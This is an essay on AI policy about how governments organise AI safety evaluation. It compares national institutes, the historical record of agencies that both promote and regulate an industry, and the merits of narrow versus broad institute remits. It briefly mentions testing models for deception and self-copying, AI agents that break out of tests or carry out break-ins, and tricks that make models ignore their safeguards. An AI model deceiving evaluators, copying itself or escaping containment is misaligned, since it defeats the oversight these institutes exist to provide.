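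This agenda differs greatly from AISI's, but the two overlap. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Marathi or Tamil, so testing in local languages can uncover ways to get dangerous instructions as well as insults or stereotypes. A network of universities is well suited to finding such faults, but less suited to handling classified information or testing an unreleased model in four days, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

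The electronics ministry also writes the rules for online platforms. Since February 2026, the rules have required labels on realistic AI-generated content and given platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. The ministry promotes AI, coordinates the safety network and regulates some harms. A separate Data Protection Board enforces the privacy law, whose main duties India is phasing in.

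### China's different division

China regulates public-facing AI more strictly than any other country in this group. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces rules that took effect in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, January 2023 for deepfakes and similar content, and August 2023 for generative AI. Before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the regulator.

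The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these. In effect, China has a pre-release test with legal force, which neither Britain nor the United States has. But much of the test measures political obedience, and a model could pass easily and still be good at designing a cyber-attack. The generative AI rules also do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

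China's National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are mainly responsible for promoting AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Both promoting bodies also signed the 2023 generative AI rules, so promotion is only partly separate from the internet regulator. The final rules were milder than the draft, probably partly because of officials responsible for growth.

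No Chinese public body has the same role as AISI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The Shanghai laboratory has worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, on a framework for frontier risks, and has tested models for deception, self-copying and the ability to help with biological and cyber attacks. Some members also develop AI, so they know the technology well but may have to judge their own work or that of close colleagues. The association cannot require developers to submit models.

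Official interest in these risks has grown. In September 2025, a national standards committee published a governance framework that covers loss of control and help with weapons. If the compulsory assessments later include such risks, the Cyberspace Administration could enforce limits on frontier models more quickly than most Western governments could. But it would first need people who can test for these risks, which its current questions barely cover.

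### What the institutes gain from the international network

Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with the European Commission, France, Kenya, Britain and the United States. The members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. India and China were not among the ten members that UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed a year later.

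Small institutes gain most from joint tests. Members of the network have compared ways of testing the same models, checked how models behave in different languages, and examined agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Japan's institute led the work on joint testing with only about 30 staff. A result that several teams can reproduce is more convincing than one institute's claim, especially if that institute belongs to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. But data leaks and fraud are much closer to present harms than to mass casualties, and members are less likely to share classified tests for biological-weapons risks.

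In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds that shared methods would "build trust and support confident adoption".

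The new name makes membership easier for an institute whose ministry wants to promote AI, because an industry department has little reason to object to better measurement. It also follows the British and American decisions to drop "safety" from their institutes' names. The practical work has continued. Members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. An agreed method can save an institute of 20 or 30 people months of work.

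The network cannot give its members access to models, so each institute still needs a developer's consent or a national law. In September 2026, AISI, the network's coordinator, lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic after the White House asked the companies to withhold them. The United States is also a member of the network.

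## What happens when one agency promotes an industry and polices it

The US Commerce Department, the European Commission and, since the reorganisation of July 2026, Britain's Cabinet Office all promote AI and house the people who test it. Governments in the United States, Japan and Britain once combined promotion and oversight in much the same way for nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling or food. They separated the two jobs, at least formally, after an accident, an epidemic or years of complaints. Separation clearly helped in some of these cases but made little difference in others.

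### The case for combining them

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, saw no conflict between her institute's work and the Commerce Department's interest in growth. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she said at a July 2024 think-tank event, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, agreed that few people would buy an electric car with a 10% chance of catching fire. Kelly thought companies had their own reason to cooperate, because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), she described safety as a key part of the department's role in leading American innovation.

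Others have also argued that safety work supports innovation. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares it to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. Australian assistant minister Charlton has said that safety and innovation are partners, not rivals.

Safety builds trust only if buyers can tell which products are safe. CSIS's example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly and advertise good results. A similar scheme for AI could especially help small companies, which often cannot afford to test models themselves.

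Kelly's argument works for ordinary reliability but is much weaker for catastrophic risk, which was her institute's main subject. Buyers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or invent figures, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is safer for everybody else. A driver may die if the car's brakes fail, but a bank that uses a chatbot loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger design a pathogen, at least until the pathogen spreads.

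The argument also does not settle who should do the safety work. NHTSA is not responsible for selling cars, which is one reason to believe its ratings. A suspicious buyer would trust a certificate less if it came from an agency whose budget depended on sales.

A better reason to combine the jobs is that each can inform the other. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a study of regulators with more than one mission, describes how Congress debated this after the financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, argued that the central bank's expertise made it uniquely qualified to supervise large banks. Supporters added that supervision gave it useful data for setting monetary policy. Critics replied that the Fed might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor.

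Congress compromised. It left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to take charge of it. It moved consumer protection from several financial agencies to a new bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve but has its own head, appointed by the president.

Safety staff in a combined agency may also hear about growth policy while colleagues are still writing it, whereas a separate regulator may learn of a plan only after ministers have announced it and companies have begun spending money on it. Britain's pilots of AI security checks on government systems would probably have been harder to arrange between two distant departments.

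### What the multitask model predicts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when employees have several tasks, pay affects which tasks they attend to as well as how hard they work. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

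Some invented numbers show how this could happen in an agency. Suppose ministers reward it, through its budget and its leaders' careers, with 3 points for each unit of effort on promotion (p) and 1 point for each unit on safety (s). Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so that the total cost is half the square of all the effort. The agency's net gain is

3p + s − ½(p + s)².

The next unit of effort on either job subtracts p + s points, where p and s are the units already put into promotion and safety. Promotion earns 3 points per unit, three times as much as safety, so the agency puts all its effort into promotion and stops when the next unit would subtract 3 points. It does 3 units of promotion and no safety, for a net gain of 4.5 points. Moving one unit to safety would reduce its reward by 2 points without changing the deduction for effort.

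A separate safety body with the same reward has a net gain of s − ½s², which is highest when s = 1. The promotion agency still does 3 units. Splitting the work gives the government a unit of safety work that nobody would otherwise have done, but it must now support 4 units of effort instead of 3.

If ministers raise the combined agency's reward for safety from 1 to 2, nothing changes, because promotion still brings a larger reward. If they raise it above 3, the agency abandons promotion. In the separate safety body, a reward of 2 produces 2 units of safety.

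In practice, ministers would struggle to reward safety because they cannot easily count disasters that did not happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer cannot measure an important task, it may do best to pay a fixed wage rather than reward only the tasks it can measure. In the example, if ministers cut the reward for promotion to 1 point, the agency would divide its effort between the jobs however they asked, but it would do only 1 unit of work in total.

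This is probably too pessimistic about people. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and will do some work without extra reward. A safety institute tends to attract staff who care about safety, and some will keep working on it even if the minister prefers to talk about data centres. But the rewards still affect which posts managers fill and which reports they publish.

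The result reverses when effort on one job makes the other cheaper. To see this, let the cost be

½p² + ½s² + kps,

where k measures how much the jobs interfere with each other. The earlier example is the case where k = 1. A negative k means that the jobs help each other, perhaps because the same engineers and information are useful for both. Assume that two separate agencies share neither.

| How the jobs interact | k | One agency | Two agencies |
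|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the same effort | 1 | 3 promotion, 0 safety | 3 promotion, 1 safety |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 3 promotion, 1 safety | 3 promotion, 1 safety |
| Each makes the other cheaper | −½ | 4.7 promotion, 3.3 safety | 3 promotion, 1 safety |

When k is −½, the combined agency does more of both jobs, and a higher reward for promotion also increases its safety work. But with these rewards, it does no safety work once k reaches one-third, which is short of complete competition between the jobs.

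When one agency both promotes and polices an industry, the two jobs can help each other or conflict. An engineer who understands reactors can help the agency decide which designs to fund and which to inspect. But if an inspection finds a fault in a design the agency has just funded, someone has to delay the project and explain the wasted money.

Another argument for splitting the work is that some tasks are harder to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers should give the hardest to measure to one and the easiest to the other. The employer can then reward measurable work without tempting anyone to neglect the tasks that are hard to measure. They accept that some tasks cannot be divided this way. For example, a factory worker controls both how fast a product is made and how well.

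Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied the theory to American government agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He expects an agency to do too little on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one. He stresses that this can happen even if the agency's officials want what Congress wants and the industry has not captured the agency.

### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly argued that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a serious accident or limit the damage. Congress split the commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

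Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which was too preoccupied with licensing plants. This is not very surprising, since many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Regulation became much stricter after the accident, and no American commercial reactor has had one as serious since. The industry also set up its own organisation to inspect plants, so the regulator was not solely responsible for this record.

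A body responsible only for safety can have the opposite bias, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets little credit for cheap electricity. Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that American regulation makes plants slow and expensive to build. Fifty years after the split, politicians put some concern for growth back into the safety regulator's job. In 2024 Congress told it to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to set firm deadlines for licensing decisions.

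Japan separated the two roles much later. At the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, its nuclear regulator was part of the economy and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Carrigan notes that criticism of this arrangement closely resembled the American debate of the 1970s. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In September 2012 the government launched the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry.

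The Japanese regulator has been much tougher than its predecessor. It introduced new safety standards in 2013, and no reactor restarted under them until 2015. By the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault underneath, the first time it had formally refused permission to restart. Japan is the best example here of a split that changed a regulator's behaviour, though the disaster would have made any regulator more cautious.

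Even so, Japan's industry ministry has recovered some influence. In 2023 parliament moved the rules on how long nuclear reactors may operate into a law the ministry administers. One of the nuclear regulator's five commissioners publicly opposed the related change to the regulator's own rules.

### Aviation

When Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, it told the agency both to develop civil aviation and to regulate its safety, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* explains. Critics attacked this combination after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. Congress changed the law that autumn, in a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

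In 1996, Congress removed some of the language directing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote aviation, but left some in place. Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* summarises the law as making the FAA responsible only for promoting aviation safety. But Biber quotes the federal code as it stood in 2000, under which the FAA's head "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics" as well as safety.

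The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down because of incorrect readings from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a practice Congress had encouraged. A House of Representatives committee later found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

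The FAA had too little expertise of its own to check a complicated aircraft without the manufacturer, and its managers knew that a delay would help Boeing's European rival, Airbus. An agency whose only mission was safety would have had the same difficulties, so the few promotional words left in the statute don't explain everything that went wrong. Congress addressed these difficulties more directly in December 2020, when it gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA also limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

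Aviation also shows that a regulator with this history can oversee a very safe industry. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Better aircraft, training and reporting contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the 1996 law.

### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service is often the first example people give of a conflicted regulator. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because its three missions conflicted.

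There was plenty of evidence that the agency was close to the industry. The department's inspector general found in 2008 that revenue staff had accepted meals, trips and golf from oil companies. A report in May 2010 found that staff at an inspection office in Louisiana had accepted hunting and fishing trips. One employee said that most of the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns. The agency could also use some of the revenue from oil and gas leases for its own budget, an incentive similar to the larger reward for promotion in the model.

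Carrigan studied the agency's history, budgets and appearances before Congress, and concluded that collecting revenue probably did little to weaken safety regulation, because different divisions did the two jobs and had little to do with each other. They were separated deliberately, because the US Geological Survey had done both jobs before 1982 and neglected revenue collection. The new structure protected revenue collection but made it hard for the divisions to coordinate where their work overlapped. For most of the agency's life, poor coordination caused it more trouble than any conflict of goals.

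The same division, however, handled both leasing and safety. This arrangement was also a response to an earlier failure, when two agencies shared the work and coordinated it badly. Carrigan accepts that combining leasing and safety made it easier to neglect safety in favour of drilling, but he attributes the neglect mainly to politicians and a public that wanted more domestic oil. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, although its staff might have found it easier to object.

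By October 2011, the government had divided the work among a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In 2019 the Trump administration relaxed parts of a well-safety rule that the bureau had introduced after the spill. Separating the safety and leasing bureaus did not prevent this, because both answered to the same department and president.

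### Food

Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety when vets identified mad cow disease, or BSE, in 1986. For years ministers assured the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, variant CJD, which has killed almost 180 people in Britain.

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips found that officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and had given too much reassurance because they were anxious to prevent an overreaction. It did not conclude that the ministry had favoured farmers at consumers' expense. But a ministry responsible for the beef trade had an obvious reason to worry about overreaction, so its dual role may have influenced its judgement without anyone intending to mislead the public. That kind of influence is harder to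 prove than a deliberate cover-up.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 as a government department without a minister in charge. Parliament gave it the legal right to publish its advice, so ministers could reject a warning but not easily hide it. This was a good remedy for what had gone wrong with BSE because it worked whether officials were biased or just too confident.

In 2010 the government moved most of the agency's responsibilities for labelling and nutrition in England to the farming and health departments. After inspectors found horsemeat in products labelled as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded that this split had caused confusion over who was responsible for what. The case was mostly about fraud, but the first officials to hear of it also had to treat it as a possible danger to health.

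### What comparisons across agencies show

Famous disasters are a biased sample because combined agencies that work well don't prompt hearings. Carrigan therefore also compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores measured how far each programme had achieved its goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
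|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another mission | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of mission scored 9 points lower on average than all the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The gap remained when Carrigan accounted for budgets and political leanings, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

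Carrigan found that mixed agencies were about equally weak at regulation and at their other work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. This differs from the prediction from the multitask example, that a combined agency will do well on promotion and badly on safety. Confusion over goals may be part of the reason for the weak scores. In the mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere, but this difference explained only about 14% of the performance gap between mixed and other agencies.

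Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), offers another reason. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies, as when an agency gives a company grants and also investigates it.

These figures don't show that splitting an agency would raise its score by 9 points. Governments may combine jobs because the jobs are difficult and closely connected, in which case the agencies would have struggled anyway. The scores also had a political bias that favored agencies with a conservative outlook under President George W. Bush. And the "other" missions included research, services and grants as well as industry promotion. The study is better evidence that mixed missions are hard to manage than that promoting an industry undermines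 safety.

Biber relied on case studies, the most detailed of which concerns the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and also protect wildlife and wilderness. Officials can count timber more easily than rare animals, which are often hard to find. Biber concludes that the Forest Service favoured timber for decades, partly because Congress asked for more of it and partly because of the agency's own culture and training. As timber became more valuable, the agency began to open areas it had previously protected. In 1964 Congress took away its power to decide which lands would count as wilderness.

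### Ways to separate the jobs, and what they cost

Splitting an agency is the remedy Biber found most often in the academic literature, but he thinks it has a limited role. He calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need constant coordination, and a new agency to coordinate them would have to balance the same conflicting goals.

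Governments can instead give a second agency the right to comment on the first one's decisions. This takes few resources and can bring out information that the first agency would prefer to ignore, but the first agency can disregard the advice. Biber's stronger version makes the second agency's judgement binding. American wildlife officials have this kind of influence over projects that might wipe out an endangered species. Binding judgements can be much more effective, but they also lead to delays and expensive lawsuits.

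Congress can also force an agency to examine the goal it neglects. Since 1970, American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects before going ahead. In 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. The requirement has made road builders and dam builders consider the environment, but it has also created a great deal of paperwork. The law does not require them to choose the least harmful option.

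When an agency is split, the government needs two sets of managers, lawyers and specialists, and the old agency's staff spend months worrying about their jobs. Breaking up the Minerals Management Service took 17 months from Salazar's announcement. Staff who once shared information as colleagues may now need a formal agreement to do so. In its review of the book Carrigan based on his dissertation, the GW Regulatory Studies Center highlights an expensive cycle in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, split them after a scandal and may combine them again when coordination fails.

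Together, the cases favour separating the people who judge safety from the people responsible for growth, but they give less support to completely separating the organisations. The two groups need different managers, budgets and measures of success, though they can still share laboratories, data and technical training. Safety staff also need a way to make unwelcome findings public, since a separate office that reports privately to the same minister may be only slightly more independent than before.

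### How far the older cases apply to AI

Safety is as hard to measure in AI as in other industries, because no one can count the pandemics a testing team has prevented. A minister can more easily report the results of promotion, such as how many companies use AI or how much they have invested in data centres.

AI evaluators also need developers' cooperation to test their models, just as the FAA needed Boeing's engineers to certify Boeing's aircraft. Moving an evaluator out of a ministry responsible for economic growth would not reduce this dependence, and it might make some developers less willing to cooperate if they had valued the ministry's support. More technical staff and a legal right of access would be better remedies.

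However, AISI and its American counterpart are evaluators, while the older agencies in these cases were regulators. A nuclear regulator with a conflict of interest can license a dangerous plant, whereas an evaluator with one can only delay, understate or withhold a finding. The evidence on dual mandates therefore applies more directly to the European Commission and South Korea's science ministry, which have legal powers over developers.

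The case for combining jobs in one agency also depends on whether those jobs help each other. An AI evaluator gets classified information from security agencies and unreleased models from developers, and promoting exports or giving grants to start-ups adds very little to that access. Combining jobs is more useful when the government is the customer, because a team that tests a model can warn the departments about to use it. A government could keep evaluators close to its security agencies and the departments that use AI, and still put a different agency in charge of promoting the industry.

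Mistakes in AI may also take longer to notice than mistakes in aviation. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after two similar crashes within five months. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to show that an evaluator has become too optimistic. In this respect it is closer to nuclear power before Three Mile Island, when officials had to rely on calculations about accidents that had not yet happened. Minor incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, provide some warning, but they reveal more about the risk of hacking than about the risk of biological weapons.

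The pace of AI development and the small size of some AI institutes make a full reorganisation less attractive. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so a new nuclear regulator has time to hire staff and write rules, but frontier AI developers may release several models in that time. An institute of 30 people, like Japan's, also could not easily spare managers and lawyers for a separate organisation. It could, however, be given the same right to publish its advice as the Food Standards Agency, which would require a change in the law but hardly any extra staff.

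## The argument over an institute confined to catastrophic risks

Even a safety institute with no duty to promote AI has to decide which dangers to study. A narrow institute would test frontier models for catastrophic risks and leave discrimination, fraud and unsafe advice to regulators, while a broad one would work on all of these. Most real institutes fall in between. AISI, for example, stopped studying bias in 2025 but still studies fraud and sexual images of children, which are serious crimes but do not cause mass casualties.

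Scholars have a similar dispute about how to define the field of AI safety. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people have defined AI safety by catastrophic harm for as long as the phrase has existed, but a better definition would draw no sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. That may be good advice for an academic field, which loses little by having vague boundaries, but an institute with about 100 technical staff has to choose what they work on.

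### The case for a narrow institute

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* sets out a detailed plan for a narrow institute. It would expand CAISI, the US evaluator, into "CAISI+", with a mandate for large-scale risks. CAISI+ would test frontier models, fund research on controlling AI, and warn the president and the National Security Council directly in an emergency. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, compared with CAISI's budget of $10 million at the time.

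Supporters of a narrow remit argue first that catastrophic harm is irreversible. A court can compensate someone rejected for a job by biased software, but compensation would be little use after an engineered pandemic. Even a small reduction in the risk could therefore be worth a lot. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, CAISI+, at $155 million a year, would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that catastrophe by about 1 in 6,500.

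Some present harms are also serious and irreversible for the people who suffer them. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores, and some of the families lost their homes. Such cases don't refute the argument that catastrophic risks warrant a separate institute because of their scale.

Another argument for a confined institute is that discrimination and fraud already have regulators, while no consumer authority tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2023, because the European AI Office has a safety unit backed by legal powers and the June 2026 executive order gave American security agencies a role in testing models' hacking skills. The order leaves out biology, so the argument still holds well for biological risks.

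A more practical reason for a narrow institute is that qualified staff are scarce. The Federation wants special hiring rules and higher pay for CAISI+ because the people it needs can earn much more at AI companies. If managers also had to oversee studies of hiring software and medical chatbots, they would have less time for frontier models. A supporter of a broad institute can reply that the two kinds of work mostly need different specialists, since a social scientist who measures discrimination would not otherwise be testing models for biological dangers. That is true if new work comes with new money. CAISI's experience suggests that it often doesn't, since its 2026 budget was less than a fifth of what the think tank IFP thinks its existing tasks require.

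Security agencies and developers may also share more with a small technical body. For some tests, evaluators need to store a copy of a model's weights, which hostile states would like to steal. The Federation proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by such states. It could have 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. AISI already has partners in defence and security. In the letter explaining its new name, Kyle (2025) wrote that its staff work with defence ministry scientists to assess what advanced AI can do in research with both civilian and military uses.

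A broad institute could keep its secrets and its research on hiring software in separate buildings, but it would be harder to stop developers' distrust of one part from affecting the other. A company might share less if it thought testers would pass evidence of a consumer-law breach to regulators in the same institute. But a narrow remit does not guarantee access either, since Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 more than a year after AISI had dropped bias from its remit.

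Finally, subjects such as bias and misinformation attract political attacks. British ministers did not give this as their reason for dropping these subjects. Kyle's letter said the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation, and a department spokesperson told UKTN, in *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". Kyle's written statement, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), came closer to this reason, saying that AISI's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

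In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. An institute known for work on those subjects would have been an easy political target. But catastrophic risk has political opponents too, and dropping a subject because politicians dislike it may encourage them to object to others.

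### The case for a broad institute

Nine months before ministers narrowed AISI's work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI and data affect society, wanted AISI to widen it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on interviews with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, argues that testing a model reveals little about the safety of a product built on it, because that also depends on who uses the product and where. A model that summarises documents well in a laboratory may still mislead a doctor who has no time to check the summary.

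Small changes made after testing can also weaken a product's safeguards, so the public may get a different version from the one testers approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on ways of testing products in the settings where people use them. It suggested starting with tools the government was trying out itself, such as Red Box, an assistant for civil servants.

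This is a good argument for testing products, but a weaker one for having AISI test them. A hospital regulator knows much more about tired doctors than AISI does. A small institute that accepted responsibility for all AI products would also disappoint nearly everyone, because there are thousands of them, compared with perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a more urgent case after the renaming. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address the harms AISI was dropping, and that neglecting them could turn the public against AI. The government replied that it remained committed to tackling bias and supporting regulators,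 but the two programmes it named were a small grant competition and a plan for a private assurance market. Birtwistle's worry that these harms would be neglected has held up well.

Defenders of the narrow remit have a better answer than the one the government gave: people who suffer discrimination mostly need a body that can investigate and order a remedy, and AISI could do neither. If a minister had a few million pounds to spend on helping these people, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could probably use it better than AISI.

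Some tests would serve both purposes. A trick that testers find for making a model ignore its safeguards may work for requests about scams or self-harm as well as weapons. Tests of what a model can do overlap much less. Knowing that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy network does not help a regulator find out whether a bank's chatbot treats customers fairly.

Another concern is whose safety counts. In 2023 the British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the government needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", where "sociotechnical" refers to studying people and technology together. AISI's website now says it evaluates risks to national security and public safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that existing tests were already particularly bad at measuring effects on minorities. Ministers kept fraud in the new remit but dropped discrimination, which,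 unlike fraud, by definition falls on particular groups.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government stopped asking what data companies train models on, it would leave those decisions to the largest platforms. Training data also matters for catastrophic risks, because one of the safeguards AISI studies is filtering out dangerous biological information. A narrow institute can therefore ask some of Full Fact's questions about data, though with a focus on pathogens rather than fairness.

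Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, said in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government should instead have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. That would have made the evaluator a promoter as well, with the conflicts between the two roles that other agencies have had.

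### A narrow core that lends its tools and staff

A government could also keep a narrow institute and require it to help others. The institute would have its own budget for frontier testing, publish its software, and lend a fixed number of specialists to regulators that asked for them. The regulators would choose the cases and enforce the law. Fixing the number matters because an institute that lends only the staff it can spare will have none to lend in the week before a major model release.

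Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a related role for AISI, helping private assurance firms become good enough to work on critical infrastructure. AISI would help set the requirements, and Britain's accreditation service would certify the firms. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. They also name jobs AISI should refuse, such as funding research or leading the government's use of AI.

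The evidence that this design works is good for tools but limited for staff. Other evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. AISI's specialists work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office, but neither regulates how companies treat consumers. There is little public evidence of AISI's staff helping the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) or Ofcom build a case against a company, and Ofcom used its own researchers to examine Grok.

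Older measurement laboratories provide more encouraging examples. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST could not order anyone to fix an algorithm, but it gave buyers, campaigners and legislators figures that were hard to dismiss. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that a police face-recognition system made more false matches for black and Asian people at some settings, and the ICO asked the Home Office for an urgent explanation. Both laboratories could check whether two photographs really showed the same person. AISI would often have no equally simple test, for example when judging whether a chatbot has given fair advice.

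### Five cases near the boundary

The choice of remit makes more difference for some harms than for others.

| Case | Main owner if the institute is narrow | What a broad institute would add | What could fall between bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Police and financial regulators | Tests of scam and voice-cloning tools | Makers of cheap tools |
| Abusive images of children | Police and the online safety regulator | Tests of image models before release | Legal permission to test |
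| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Consumer regulators and courts | Studies of long-term use | Private conversations with general-purpose chatbots |
| Mass persuasion | Election and media regulators, for some content | Experiments on how models persuade | Legal but misleading political argument |
| Agents that break out of tests | The institute | Little, because this is already core work | Power to investigate |

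Fraud shows how hard it is to confine an institute to catastrophic risks. The Federation's proposal for CAISI+, which concerns large-scale risks, cites a 442% increase in AI-enhanced voice phishing in 2024 as part of the problem. Yet a scammer does not need a frontier model to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, so an institute that tested only the most capable models could miss the tools that criminals actually use. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000, but the scheme imposes no obligations on the company whose software cloned the voice.

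Abusive images of children cause the least argument, because making them is a crime and almost everybody wants it stopped. But anyone who tested whether a model would produce them risked committing the same crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exemption for authorised testers, including developers and child-protection charities. Without an exemption, widening an institute's remit beyond catastrophic risks would not make it any more able to test for these images.

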